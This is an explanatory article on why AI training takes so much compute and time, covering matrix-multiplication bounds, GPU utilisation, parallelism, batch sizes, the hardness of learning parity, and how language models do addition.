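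That constant is huge. OpenAI's October argument established the bound without constructing an algorithm. Pass (2026) constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, starting from a way to multiply many polynomials by the same polynomial $A$. Instead of computing each $AP_j$ separately, the method computes $c$ products of the form $A(P_j - zP_{j+1})$ and adds them with suitable shifts. The middle terms cancel, leaving only $AP_1$ and $z^cAP_{c+1}$ with a gap between them, and from these the computer can work back to all the others. The gap has room for the middle part of one more product, so the method produces $c + 2$ outputs from $c$ multiplications.

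That gain is small, and longer polynomials offset part of it, so the method has to compound it by repeating the trick in many variables at once. With the sizes in Pass's proof, the method needs more than a hundred variables to beat even Strassen's exponent, and by then the basic block has over $10^{200}$ rows, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the usual term for a method that is faster only on inputs too large to exist.

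Somebody may find a more compact method, but there is a limit to what it could save. According to Maier, multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. This lower bound is also in the November preprint, but the Lean version doesn't cover it. At $n$ = 10,000 the bound is 500 million, so an exact method could improve on the schoolbook number by a factor of at most 2,000. At $n$ = 2,048, the shorter side of a DeepSeek-V3 expert, the limit is a factor of about 600. A practical method may save far less. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that the October technique can't lower the exponent any further, since no combination of its ingredients goes below 9/4.

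Strassen's method from 1969 is the one engineers use, usually for a single round of splitting. One round needs seven-eighths as many multiplications as the ordinary method, so it makes the work at most 14% faster. It also needs 18 additions of blocks instead of four, but these are a tiny part of the arithmetic. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the round saves over 200 operations for each one used in the additions. But multiplying blocks uses each number thousands of times after fetching it, while adding blocks uses it once, and the chip may have to write the sums to main memory and read them back. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this memory traffic can cancel the gain.

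Experiments with 8-bit numbers on an Nvidia H20 GPU show how much the speed of Strassen's method depends on the programming. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the first attempt at one round took two to three times as long as ordinary matrix multiplication, and two rounds took 28 times as long. A later version of the single round, running inside a language model on batches of 8,192 tokens, took about 89% of the ordinary time, close to the ideal of 87.5%. Its inputs had to stay between −63 and 63, about half the usual range, so that the sum of two would fit in 8 bits. Zhu and colleagues wrote software that chooses among Strassen's method and its relatives to suit the chip and the matrices. Across two GPUs and several CPUs, it outperformed the manufacturers' libraries by 8% to 18%.

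Both results come from running models that had already been trained. If one round worked equally well throughout training, the DeepSeek-V3 run would have needed about $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations instead of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The mixture of experts saved far more because it skips most of the multiplications instead of doing them faster. It reduced the operations by a factor of 18 compared with a network that used all its parameters for every token. OpenAI's lower bound doesn't limit savings of that kind, because it applies to the exact product of two arbitrary matrices and not to the number of such products a network needs in order to learn.

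## Why does training take weeks or months on the fastest machines?

The length of a training run depends on the number of operations, the number of chips, and how fast each chip works in practice:

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times P \times U}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $n$ is the number of chips, $P$ is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and $U$ is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed that goes to useful work.

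DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, which comes to 1,301 hours, or 54 days. Each GPU averaged about 343 trillion FLOP/s. An H800's peak with 16-bit floating-point numbers is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the utilisation was 35%. However, DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and the utilisation relative to that peak was only 17%. At the full 16-bit peak, the run would have taken 19 days.

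DeepSeek's own figure is a little higher, at 39% of the 16-bit peak (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). It includes attention, which raises the count from 222 billion to about 250 billion operations per token. The paper also gives a figure of 44%, which counts comparisons with later tokens even though the model ignores them. Utilisation figures are only comparable if they count the same operations and use the same peak.

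ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55% utilisation when training an ordinary 175-billion-parameter network on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for a mixture of experts on Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs. Training can still be fast at low utilisation. The B300's 16-bit peak is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so 21% is about 470 trillion FLOP/s, which is more than DeepSeek got from each H800.

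### Keeping the arithmetic circuits busy

Chips fall short of their peak speed partly because data doesn't reach the arithmetic circuits fast enough. The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, work out the intensity needed to keep the circuits of Nvidia's H100 busy. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second, while its main memory can transfer 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so a calculation has to do about 300 multiply-adds per byte.

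The roofline model turns this into a speed limit:

$$\text{speed} \le \min(\text{peak speed},\; \text{intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth}).$$

A graph of this limit rises with intensity and then goes flat at the peak, like the edge of a roof.

Multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices takes 256³, or about 16.8 million, multiply-adds. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3 × 256² bytes, or about 197,000. The intensity is 85 multiply-adds per byte, so memory limits the chip to 29% of its peak. For square matrices, the intensity is a third of the number of rows, and the arithmetic and memory transfers take equally long at about 896 rows. With 4,096 rows, the arithmetic takes over four times as long as the transfers, and the chip can in principle run at full speed.

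This is one reason adding chips can lower utilisation. If engineers divide the 4,096-row multiplication evenly among 512 chips, each chip gets a piece with only 512 rows and columns. That piece has an intensity of 171, which limits the chip to 57% of its peak even before it exchanges data with other chips.

### Dividing a network among thousands of chips

Engineers have several ways to divide the work, and large runs combine them.

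| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole network and part of the batch | Gradients, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each matrix | Partial sums, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of one group of layers, which the next group needs |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens, on their way to and from their experts |

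In data parallelism, the copies must average their gradients before changing the weights. Each copy receives about two numbers per parameter, one while the totals are adding up and one when the finished totals come back. Suppose each GPU holds a copy of a network with a billion parameters, uses 16-bit gradients and has a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second. The exchange then takes 0.08 seconds. At 400 trillion FLOP/s, the GPU spends 15 microseconds on each token, so it needs about 5,300 tokens per step to stay busy for that long. A batch of 4 million tokens is therefore enough for only about 750 GPUs. A larger network doesn't change the number of GPUs, because the gradients and the arithmetic grow in proportion to each other.

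Tensor parallelism needs much more communication. In the layer used earlier to explain the systolic array, $a = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and $b = x_1 + 4x_2$. If one chip holds the weights for $x_1$ and another holds those for $x_2$, then for the inputs (5, 6) the first chip gets 10 and 5, and the second gets 18 and 24. The chips must exchange these numbers and add them to get the outputs, 28 and 29. In a large network this happens in every layer for every token, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the links are fastest. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because its H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with regulations, have less than half the H100's bandwidth between GPUs in the same server.

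Pipeline parallelism exchanges less data, but chips have to wait for one another. The chips with the last layers can't start until the first results reach them, and those with the first layers finish their forward passes early and wait for the error signals to come back. Engineers reduce this idle time, called the pipeline bubble, by cutting the batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another. With $p$ groups of layers and $m$ pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction

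$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}$$

of the time. With 16 groups, as in DeepSeek's run, 4 pieces would leave the chips idle 79% of the time and 120 pieces would leave them idle 11% of it. But smaller pieces also mean smaller matrices and lower arithmetic intensity.

A better schedule can fill some of the gaps. In the backward pass, earlier layers wait only for the error signals, so chips can delay computing the weight gradients until they would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek's schedule does this and also sends pieces in from both ends of the pipeline. Even so, Zhao and colleagues measured 2.06 seconds of idle time in each 19.9-second step.

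DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Sending tokens to their experts and back would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek hid most of this delay by having the GPUs compute on one piece of the batch while transferring another, and by sending each token to at most four servers. The transfers still used 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU, which could otherwise have done arithmetic.

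### Faults and restarts

*MoFa* (2025) explains that a single failed GPU can stop the entire job because the other chips need its results. To avoid starting over, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, the software has to detect the problem, replace any broken hardware, reconnect the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that recovery is slow because Nvidia's communication software waits ten minutes by default before it treats a connection as failed, and reconnecting 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds.

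Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours and one per 51,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate per GPU-hour, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. If each recovery took ten minutes, recoveries would take up a third of the running time.

Good recovery software keeps the losses much smaller. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Meta's run spent over 90% of its time training, and that a system called ByteRobust kept training going 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. *Leto* (2026) cites the share of failures that need only a quick restart on the same hardware as 23% for 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% for a study with 256 GPUs. Restarts can also slow training after it resumes. In the Beam run, the warm-up after restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%.

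DeepSeek's figure of 54 days probably leaves out such interruptions. Its total of 2.664 million GPU-hours is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 it reports per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek seems to have calculated the total from its normal training speed. But it says pre-training took less than two months, so interruptions can't have added much more than a week.

### When more chips stop helping

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. Once DeepSeek's batch reached its full size of 63 million tokens, each step took about 20 seconds, and the run needed roughly 240,000 steps. Extra chips can make each step faster, or they can process a larger batch so that training needs fewer steps.

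A larger batch helps because the gradient from a few examples is a poor estimate of the gradient for all the text. Averaging over more examples removes some of the noise, which makes it safe to change the weights by more in one step. Once the estimate is good, however, doubling the batch doubles the work and hardly improves the step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the trade-off with the formula

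$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1.$$

$S$ is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and $E$ is the number of examples processed in those steps. $S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps needed with very large batches, and $E_{\min}$ is the fewest examples needed with very small ones. The critical batch size is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

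Suppose a network needs at least a trillion tokens and at least 250,000 steps. The critical batch size is then 4 million tokens:

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 2,750,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 4 million | 500,000 | 2 trillion |
| 40 million | 275,000 | 11 trillion |

Suppose the number of chips grows with the batch and each step takes the same time. Going from the first row to the second then takes ten times as many chips and makes training 5.5 times faster. Another tenfold increase in chips makes it only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much compute.

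McCandlish and colleagues also proposed predicting the critical batch size from the "noise scale", which is roughly the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient. It predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on tasks such as image recognition and video games. It seems to be much less accurate for today's language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) that it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude.

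Researchers directly measured the largest batch size that does no harm by taking partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and training them for another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes. This limit was close to zero at the start of training, then rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. The researchers then trained a new 1-billion-parameter model, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice during the run. The model reached a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps. DeepSeek did something similar, increasing its batch size fivefold over the first 469 billion tokens.

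The trade-off formula has held up better than the noise scale. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that it fitted their language models fairly well, except for very small batches. In their experiments, the critical batch size grew with the amount of training text but didn't depend on the size of the network. They cite an earlier fit by Zhang and colleagues, in which the batch size that requires 20% more text than the minimum is $22.91 \times D^{0.47}$ tokens. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 35 million tokens, a little over half the batch that DeepSeek used. That is a long extrapolation, since the fit comes from a network with 302 million parameters.

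A more recent experiment is consistent with a batch-size limit in the millions of tokens for short runs. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (March 2026), a network trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens.

The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately, while the newer Muon and SOAP account for how the weights in a matrix relate to one another. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. The largest network they tested was a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters. They point out that each expert in such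 a network processes only a fraction of the batch. In DeepSeek-V3, a batch of 63 million tokens gives each of the 256 selectable experts about 2 million on average.

### How large can a three-month run get?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how far companies could scale up training before these problems became serious. They simplified the network to a stack of matrix multiplications and assumed that training lasts three months and uses 20 tokens per parameter. They also assumed that GPUs never fail and that the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute.

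The hardest limit comes from latency. Starting a matrix multiplication on a GPU takes a few microseconds however small the matrices are, and so does sending the result to another GPU. Together, the two delays take about 9 microseconds. A network with 100 blocks has about 400 multiplications per step that must run one after another, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months allows about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the network could process 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. By the $6ND$ rule, that is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips can't raise this limit, because it doesn't shorten the delays.

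Limited bandwidth makes training inefficient well before that. The table shows the size at which, in their simulations, an ordinary network's utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, with fast links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
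| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| No hardware improvements, but batch size grows with the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ |

The first figure is about 6,000 times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their formulas could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The table also shows that the rate at which the batch can grow matters most, and this rate depends more on how networks learn than on the chips.

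Newer hardware has begun to raise the limits. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs with links that carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 50 for the network links between DeepSeek's servers.

Batches have grown too. In the simplest version of the analysis, the limits are proportional to the square of the batch size, divided by the ratio of total parameters to those used per token. DeepSeek's batch is about 16 times the assumed 4 million tokens, which alone would raise the limits by a factor of about 250. Its mixture-of-experts model has a ratio of 18, so the net gain is about 14 times. The 2024 estimate of where efficiency begins to fall is therefore probably too low. Cost may be a tighter limit, because 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

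The same method gives a minimum time for DeepSeek-V3's run. If each of its 61 layers needs two multiplications in each direction, 240,000 steps take about nine minutes. No real cluster could come close to that, but the estimate shows that the run took 54 days mostly because of the number of GPUs DeepSeek had. With more GPUs, DeepSeek could have finished sooner, though less efficiently. Companies have mostly used extra chips to train larger models instead, so runs still take weeks or months.

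### Waiting for the longest answer

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Reinforcement learning is slower because the model has to write its own attempts at each problem, one token after another. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a model like DeepSeek-V3 can generate at most 67 tokens a second for each answer on a network like DeepSeek's, because every token has to travel to its experts and back in all 61 layers. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes eight minutes. With the faster links of the GB200 NVL72, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens a second, and the same answer would take 27 seconds.

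The usual method generates a whole batch of answers before it updates the weights, so each step waits for the longest answer. In tests on three sets of problems, *APRIL* (2025) found that over half the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, but a few ran almost to the maximum length. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports an experiment in which the median request took 5 seconds and the slowest 1% took at least 86 seconds. Across its tests, generating answers took 50–76% of the time in each step, and the systems doing it were idle for 17–57% of that time. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a case in which the last eight or fewer answers, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30–80% of the generation time.

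According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of generation for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. A thousand rounds would take 10 to 14 days, not counting the updates in between. Extra GPUs can generate more answers at the same time, but they do little to speed up the longest one. Tasks that require the model to act and wait for results can add further delays. If a model practises by writing programs that take an hour to test, each attempt takes at least an hour, however fast the chips are.

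Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by updating the weights while long answers are still in progress. However, the model then learns partly from answers produced by older versions of its weights, which *RollPacker* (2025) says often makes it less accurate. RollPacker instead puts the problems that lead to long answers into a few separate rounds, so most rounds finish quickly. Another method, speculative decoding, guesses several tokens ahead and has the main model check them together. *Beat the long tail* (2025) bases its guesses on the model's recent answers to the same problems, which tend to be similar. DeepSeek-V3 can use the extra module from its training to guess one token ahead. The guess is right 80–90% of the time, which makes generation about 1.8 times faster.

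## Why is it harder to learn a procedure than to carry it out?

More chips can shorten a training run, but every run still has to search for weights that perform the task. For most skills, nobody can calculate how long that search must take. Parity is an exception, which is why learning theorists have studied it for decades.

In a parity problem, the input is a string of $n$ bits, and only $k$ of them count. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those $k$ bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $n = 5$ and the second and fifth bits count. For the input 01101, both are 1, so the answer is 0. For 01100, only the second is 1, so the answer is 1. Anyone who knows which bits count can get the answer in $k - 1$ operations, by combining two of the bits, then combining the result with another, and so on. A learner has to find out which bits count from inputs and answers alone.

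A small number of examples contains enough information to determine the right 10 bits, but finding them is hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 bits from 100, and each example contradicts about half of the wrong choices, so after 50 examples the right choice is usually the only one that fits them all.

### Solving for the hidden bits

A method built for parity finds the bits easily by treating each example as an equation. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. For an input $x$ with answer $y$,

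$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_nx_n = y,$$

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose that the answer is 1 for 110, 1 for 011 and 0 for 111. Then

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0.$$

Adding $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ to $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$ cancels $s_1$ and $s_2$ and leaves $s_3 = 1$. Then $s_2 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$, so only the outer two bits count.

This is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations. It needs about $n$ examples and a number of steps that grows as $n^3$ (Kim and Suzuki, 2024, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*). For 100 bits that is around a million steps, which take one processor core less than a millisecond. The effort needed by networks trained in the usual way grows roughly as $n^k$. The table gives the numbers for $n = 100$.

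| | $k = 3$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to compute one answer | 2 | 9 |
| Examples needed for elimination | about 100 | about 100 |
| Possible sets of bits | 161,700 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| $n^k$ | 10⁶ | 10²⁰ |

The last row is a rough guide. It exceeds the number of sets mainly because it counts each set of ten bits 3.6 million times, once for each possible order.

### Why averages hide the answer

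Elimination combines individual examples, whereas gradient training runs the network on each example separately and then averages the results. The computer scientist Michael Kearns defined a class of learners with this restriction, called statistical-query learners. They can query only averages over all the examples, not individual examples, and each average they receive may be off by up to $\tau$.

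A learner can tell very little about a parity from such averages. Suppose it guesses which ten bits count and gets nine right. Flipping the wrongly chosen bit changes the guessed answer but not the true one, so over random inputs the two agree exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss. The learner therefore can't improve its guess one bit at a time.

A cleverer query doesn't help much. For any single query, the squared correlations with all the possible parities add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ of the parities can shift the average by more than the error. Each query therefore rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ sets, and with $M$ possible sets the learner needs about $M\tau^2$ queries. Estimating an average to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples. If the learner draws new examples for each query, it needs

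$$M\tau^2 \times \frac{1}{\tau^2} = M$$

examples in total. Asking for more precise averages reduces the number of queries but makes each one proportionally more expensive. For a fixed $k$, $M$ grows as $n^k$, which is where the usual estimate comes from. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives lower bounds on the order of $n^k$ queries and $n^{k-1}$ examples. The number of examples can be smaller because one batch can serve many queries.

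Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a similar result directly for gradients. A parity can depend on any subset of $d$ bits, so there are $2^d$ possible parities. The gradient's variance across these parities is at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G$ limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits, $2^d$ is about a billion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is correct. In their experiments, a network trained on about 30 bits did no better than chance in any reasonable time, even though it was large enough to represent every parity.

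Gradient training does succeed when only a few bits count. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on sparse parities, in which $k$ is small. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. For small $n$ and $k$, the number of steps was roughly in line with the statistical-query bound, though it grew faster at larger $n$. Barak and colleagues showed that the weights on the right bits had been growing slowly before the rise, too little to affect the accuracy, so the rise was not the result of a lucky guess. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the case in the table, $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, as a test for new training methods.

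Parity is not always hard to learn. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from gradients on individual random inputs, because averaging has not yet removed the information. Changing the inputs can also help. According to *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025), gradients carry little information about functions like parity unless the distribution of the inputs is carefully tuned. In an extreme case, if each input contains a single 1, its answer shows whether that bit counts, and 100 such inputs, one for each bit, determine the whole parity.

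Elimination, the purpose-built method, has a weakness too. Its huge advantage depends on perfectly clean data, and real data are rarely clean. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that 100 examples are all correct is about 1 in 38,000, and one wrong equation usually spoils the solution. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that every known algorithm for learning sparse parities from noisy examples has an exponent that grows in proportion to $k$.

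### Showing the working

Intermediate steps make parity much easier to learn. Suppose that $n = 100$ and $k = 10$, and that each example also gives the parity of two of the relevant bits, then of those two and a third, and so on up to all ten. The learner now has nine small problems, each of which requires finding the right pair among at most 108 bits and earlier results. It has to consider about 48,000 pairs in total, instead of 17 trillion sets of ten bits.

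Kim and Suzuki proved that a simple one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if the training data include the correct intermediate results. They also proved that when $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, no method relying on slightly inaccurate gradients can reliably learn the parity from the answers alone in a reasonable number of steps. Similarly, in the multiplication experiments described earlier, networks that failed when trained on only questions and answers succeeded once the training examples included the working.

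In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to give the parity of 50-bit inputs. Only a quarter of the examples showed the working, which was the running parity after each bit, before the answer. After about 10 million examples, the networks' most likely response still left out the working and was right only half the time. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and accuracy reached 100% after a tiny fraction as many examples.

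The networks had learned the long method early on, but they used it only as often as it occurred in the training data. Suppose a network writes out the working in a quarter of its attempts and is always right when it does, but guesses in the rest and is right half the time. If training keeps only the correct attempts, the ratio of long to short answers rises from 1:3 to 2:3. Another round makes it 4:3, and it doubles again with each further round. Reinforcement learning could make the long method common this way only because the training data already contained some worked examples, so it didn't have to discover the method.

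### Training three neurons

Parity is hard for learners that depend on averages, but Blum and Rivest proved a result that applies to every training method in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (conference version 1988, journal version 1992). Their network has $n$ binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron gives one of two outputs, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They showed that deciding whether any choice of weights fits a given list of examples is NP-complete.

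"NP-complete" means a fast method for this problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Blum and Rivest's proof turns a puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide items between two boxes so that none of several overlapping groups of items is entirely in one box. With items 1, 2 and 3 and groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one solution puts item 2 in one box and items 1 and 3 in the other. In the training set, each item becomes a negative example (100, 010 or 001), each group becomes a positive example (110 or 011), and 000 is also a positive example.

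If the inputs are treated as points in space, each hidden neuron defines a plane that separates some negative points from the origin. Those points represent the items in one box. A plane that cut off every item in a group would also cut off the group's own point, which has to stay on the positive side. Six more examples prevent the output neuron from combining the planes in any other way. The network can therefore fit all the examples if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast training method would solve every such puzzle quickly.

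The theorem shows that some sets of examples are hard for this network, which doesn't imply that ordinary training problems are hard. Blum and Rivest noted that a different network or input encoding might make the same examples easy. In their example, training one variant of the network is NP-complete, but a single neuron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit the same examples, and a standard method finds its weights quickly.

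*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-Complete* (2022) reports that researchers have since proved training NP-hard even for a single neuron of the "max" type in the three-weight network. Engineers still train networks with huge numbers of neurons every day, so these worst-case results are a poor guide to how hard it is to train on natural data. The paper also lists ways around the hardness, such as making assumptions about the data or letting the learner use a different kind of model from the one that generated the answers.

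The parity results are harder to dismiss because they apply to random inputs and typical choices of bits, not just to specially constructed examples. But in natural data, unlike in parity, partial knowledge usually helps. A model that uses only the previous word predicts the next one better than chance, and using two words improves the prediction further. Gradient descent can therefore improve a language model gradually, and its loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Some language skills may still resemble parity, with no improvement in prediction until the model has learned several parts, and learning those skills from answers alone could take a very large amount of compute.

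Some people base a broader argument on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. It states that all learning methods do equally well on inputs they haven't seen, when averaged over every possible way of assigning answers to inputs. For example, there are eight possible three-bit inputs. If a learner has seen yes-or-no answers for six of them, there are four ways to fill in the other two, and all four fit the examples. The learner has to assume something about the world to choose among them. But the theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible assignment, and almost all of them are random noise, whereas the real world is full of regularities. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out one method that learns well across everything people care about, and transformers already handle text, images and protein sequences.

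### Adding by rotation

A language model has no built-in instruction for addition, so it has to do sums with whatever its weights have learned. We can estimate the compute needed to add two ten-digit numbers by counting tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) notes that Llama 3.1 8B reads any whole number up to 999 as one token, so a ten-digit number takes four. The two numbers, a plus sign and an equals sign make ten tokens, and the answer takes up to four more. The model has to process only 13 of these 14, because it can stop once it has produced the last one.

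At two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 200 billion operations to add two numbers. DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, would need nearly a trillion if it split numbers into tokens in the same way. A processor needs one instruction, so the gap is far wider than the factor of 500 between a general-purpose processor and a video-encoding ASIC. The network uses the same weights for addition as for translating a poem, and it can't skip the ones that addition doesn't need.

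The answer may also be wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. All three models are fairly small, and the newest, Llama, dates from 2024.

Inside all three models, each number has a position on several circles at once and a component that grows linearly with the number, which together form a helix. A full turn corresponds to 2, 5, 10 or 100, depending on the circle. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the circle for 10 puts 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. The total is 1.5 turns, so the last digit is 5. The circle for 100 gives 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, or 95.

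To check whether the models use these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal representation of a number with the nearest point on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, this restored the model's preference for the right answer 86% as well as putting back the original representation. The figure was 66% for multiplying by 1.5, so other calculations probably use something else as well. They also cite an earlier study that attributed arithmetic in language models to a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons rather than a single algorithm.

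*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar division of labour in the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the answer, and the other works out the last digit exactly. But when a user asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do addition without any such guide. Training text contains many descriptions of efficient procedures, and a model can learn to repeat a description without learning to carry out the procedure.

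### Calling a calculator

A model can avoid the problem by writing a line of code, such as `print(4829105736 + 7718264905)`, and having ordinary software run it and return the result. A general system can call a specialised one this way, and current AI agents do so routinely.

For a single sum, the tool makes the answer more reliable but doesn't save any computation. The model has to write a dozen or more tokens to make the call, and each takes as many operations as a token of the answer would. The tool saves computation when there are many sums to do. Adding a million pairs of ten-digit numbers directly would take DeepSeek-V3 about 10¹⁸ operations. Writing a short program to do it might take 100 tokens, or 7 trillion operations, and running it would take only a few million instructions.

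Tools also change what a model has to learn. A network trained by gradients on the parity problem with $k = 10$ has to search through trillions of sets. A language model given the same examples could treat the problem as a system of equations and solve it in under a millisecond by running an elimination program. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the program works with individual examples instead of averages. The model would be using a method that mathematicians found long ago and that it learned from its training text.

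A model can pass data to other software much faster than a person can type, but like a person, it still has to choose the right tool for the problem and specify the problem correctly.

### How much data does a person need?

People often argue that neural networks learn inefficiently because they need far more data than a child does. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, sets a limit of 100 million words because children are estimated to encounter fewer than that by age 13. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times the BabyLM limit.

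Part of the difference reflects what people and models each learn. Much of a model's training text goes towards knowledge that no 13-year-old has, such as how to write legal contracts in dozens of languages or programs in dozens of programming languages. The best entries in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, came close to much larger models on tests of grammar but contained far less knowledge about the world. Their grammar scores came partly from going over the same text many times, so extra computation replaced some of the data, as in the experiments on repeated text described earlier.

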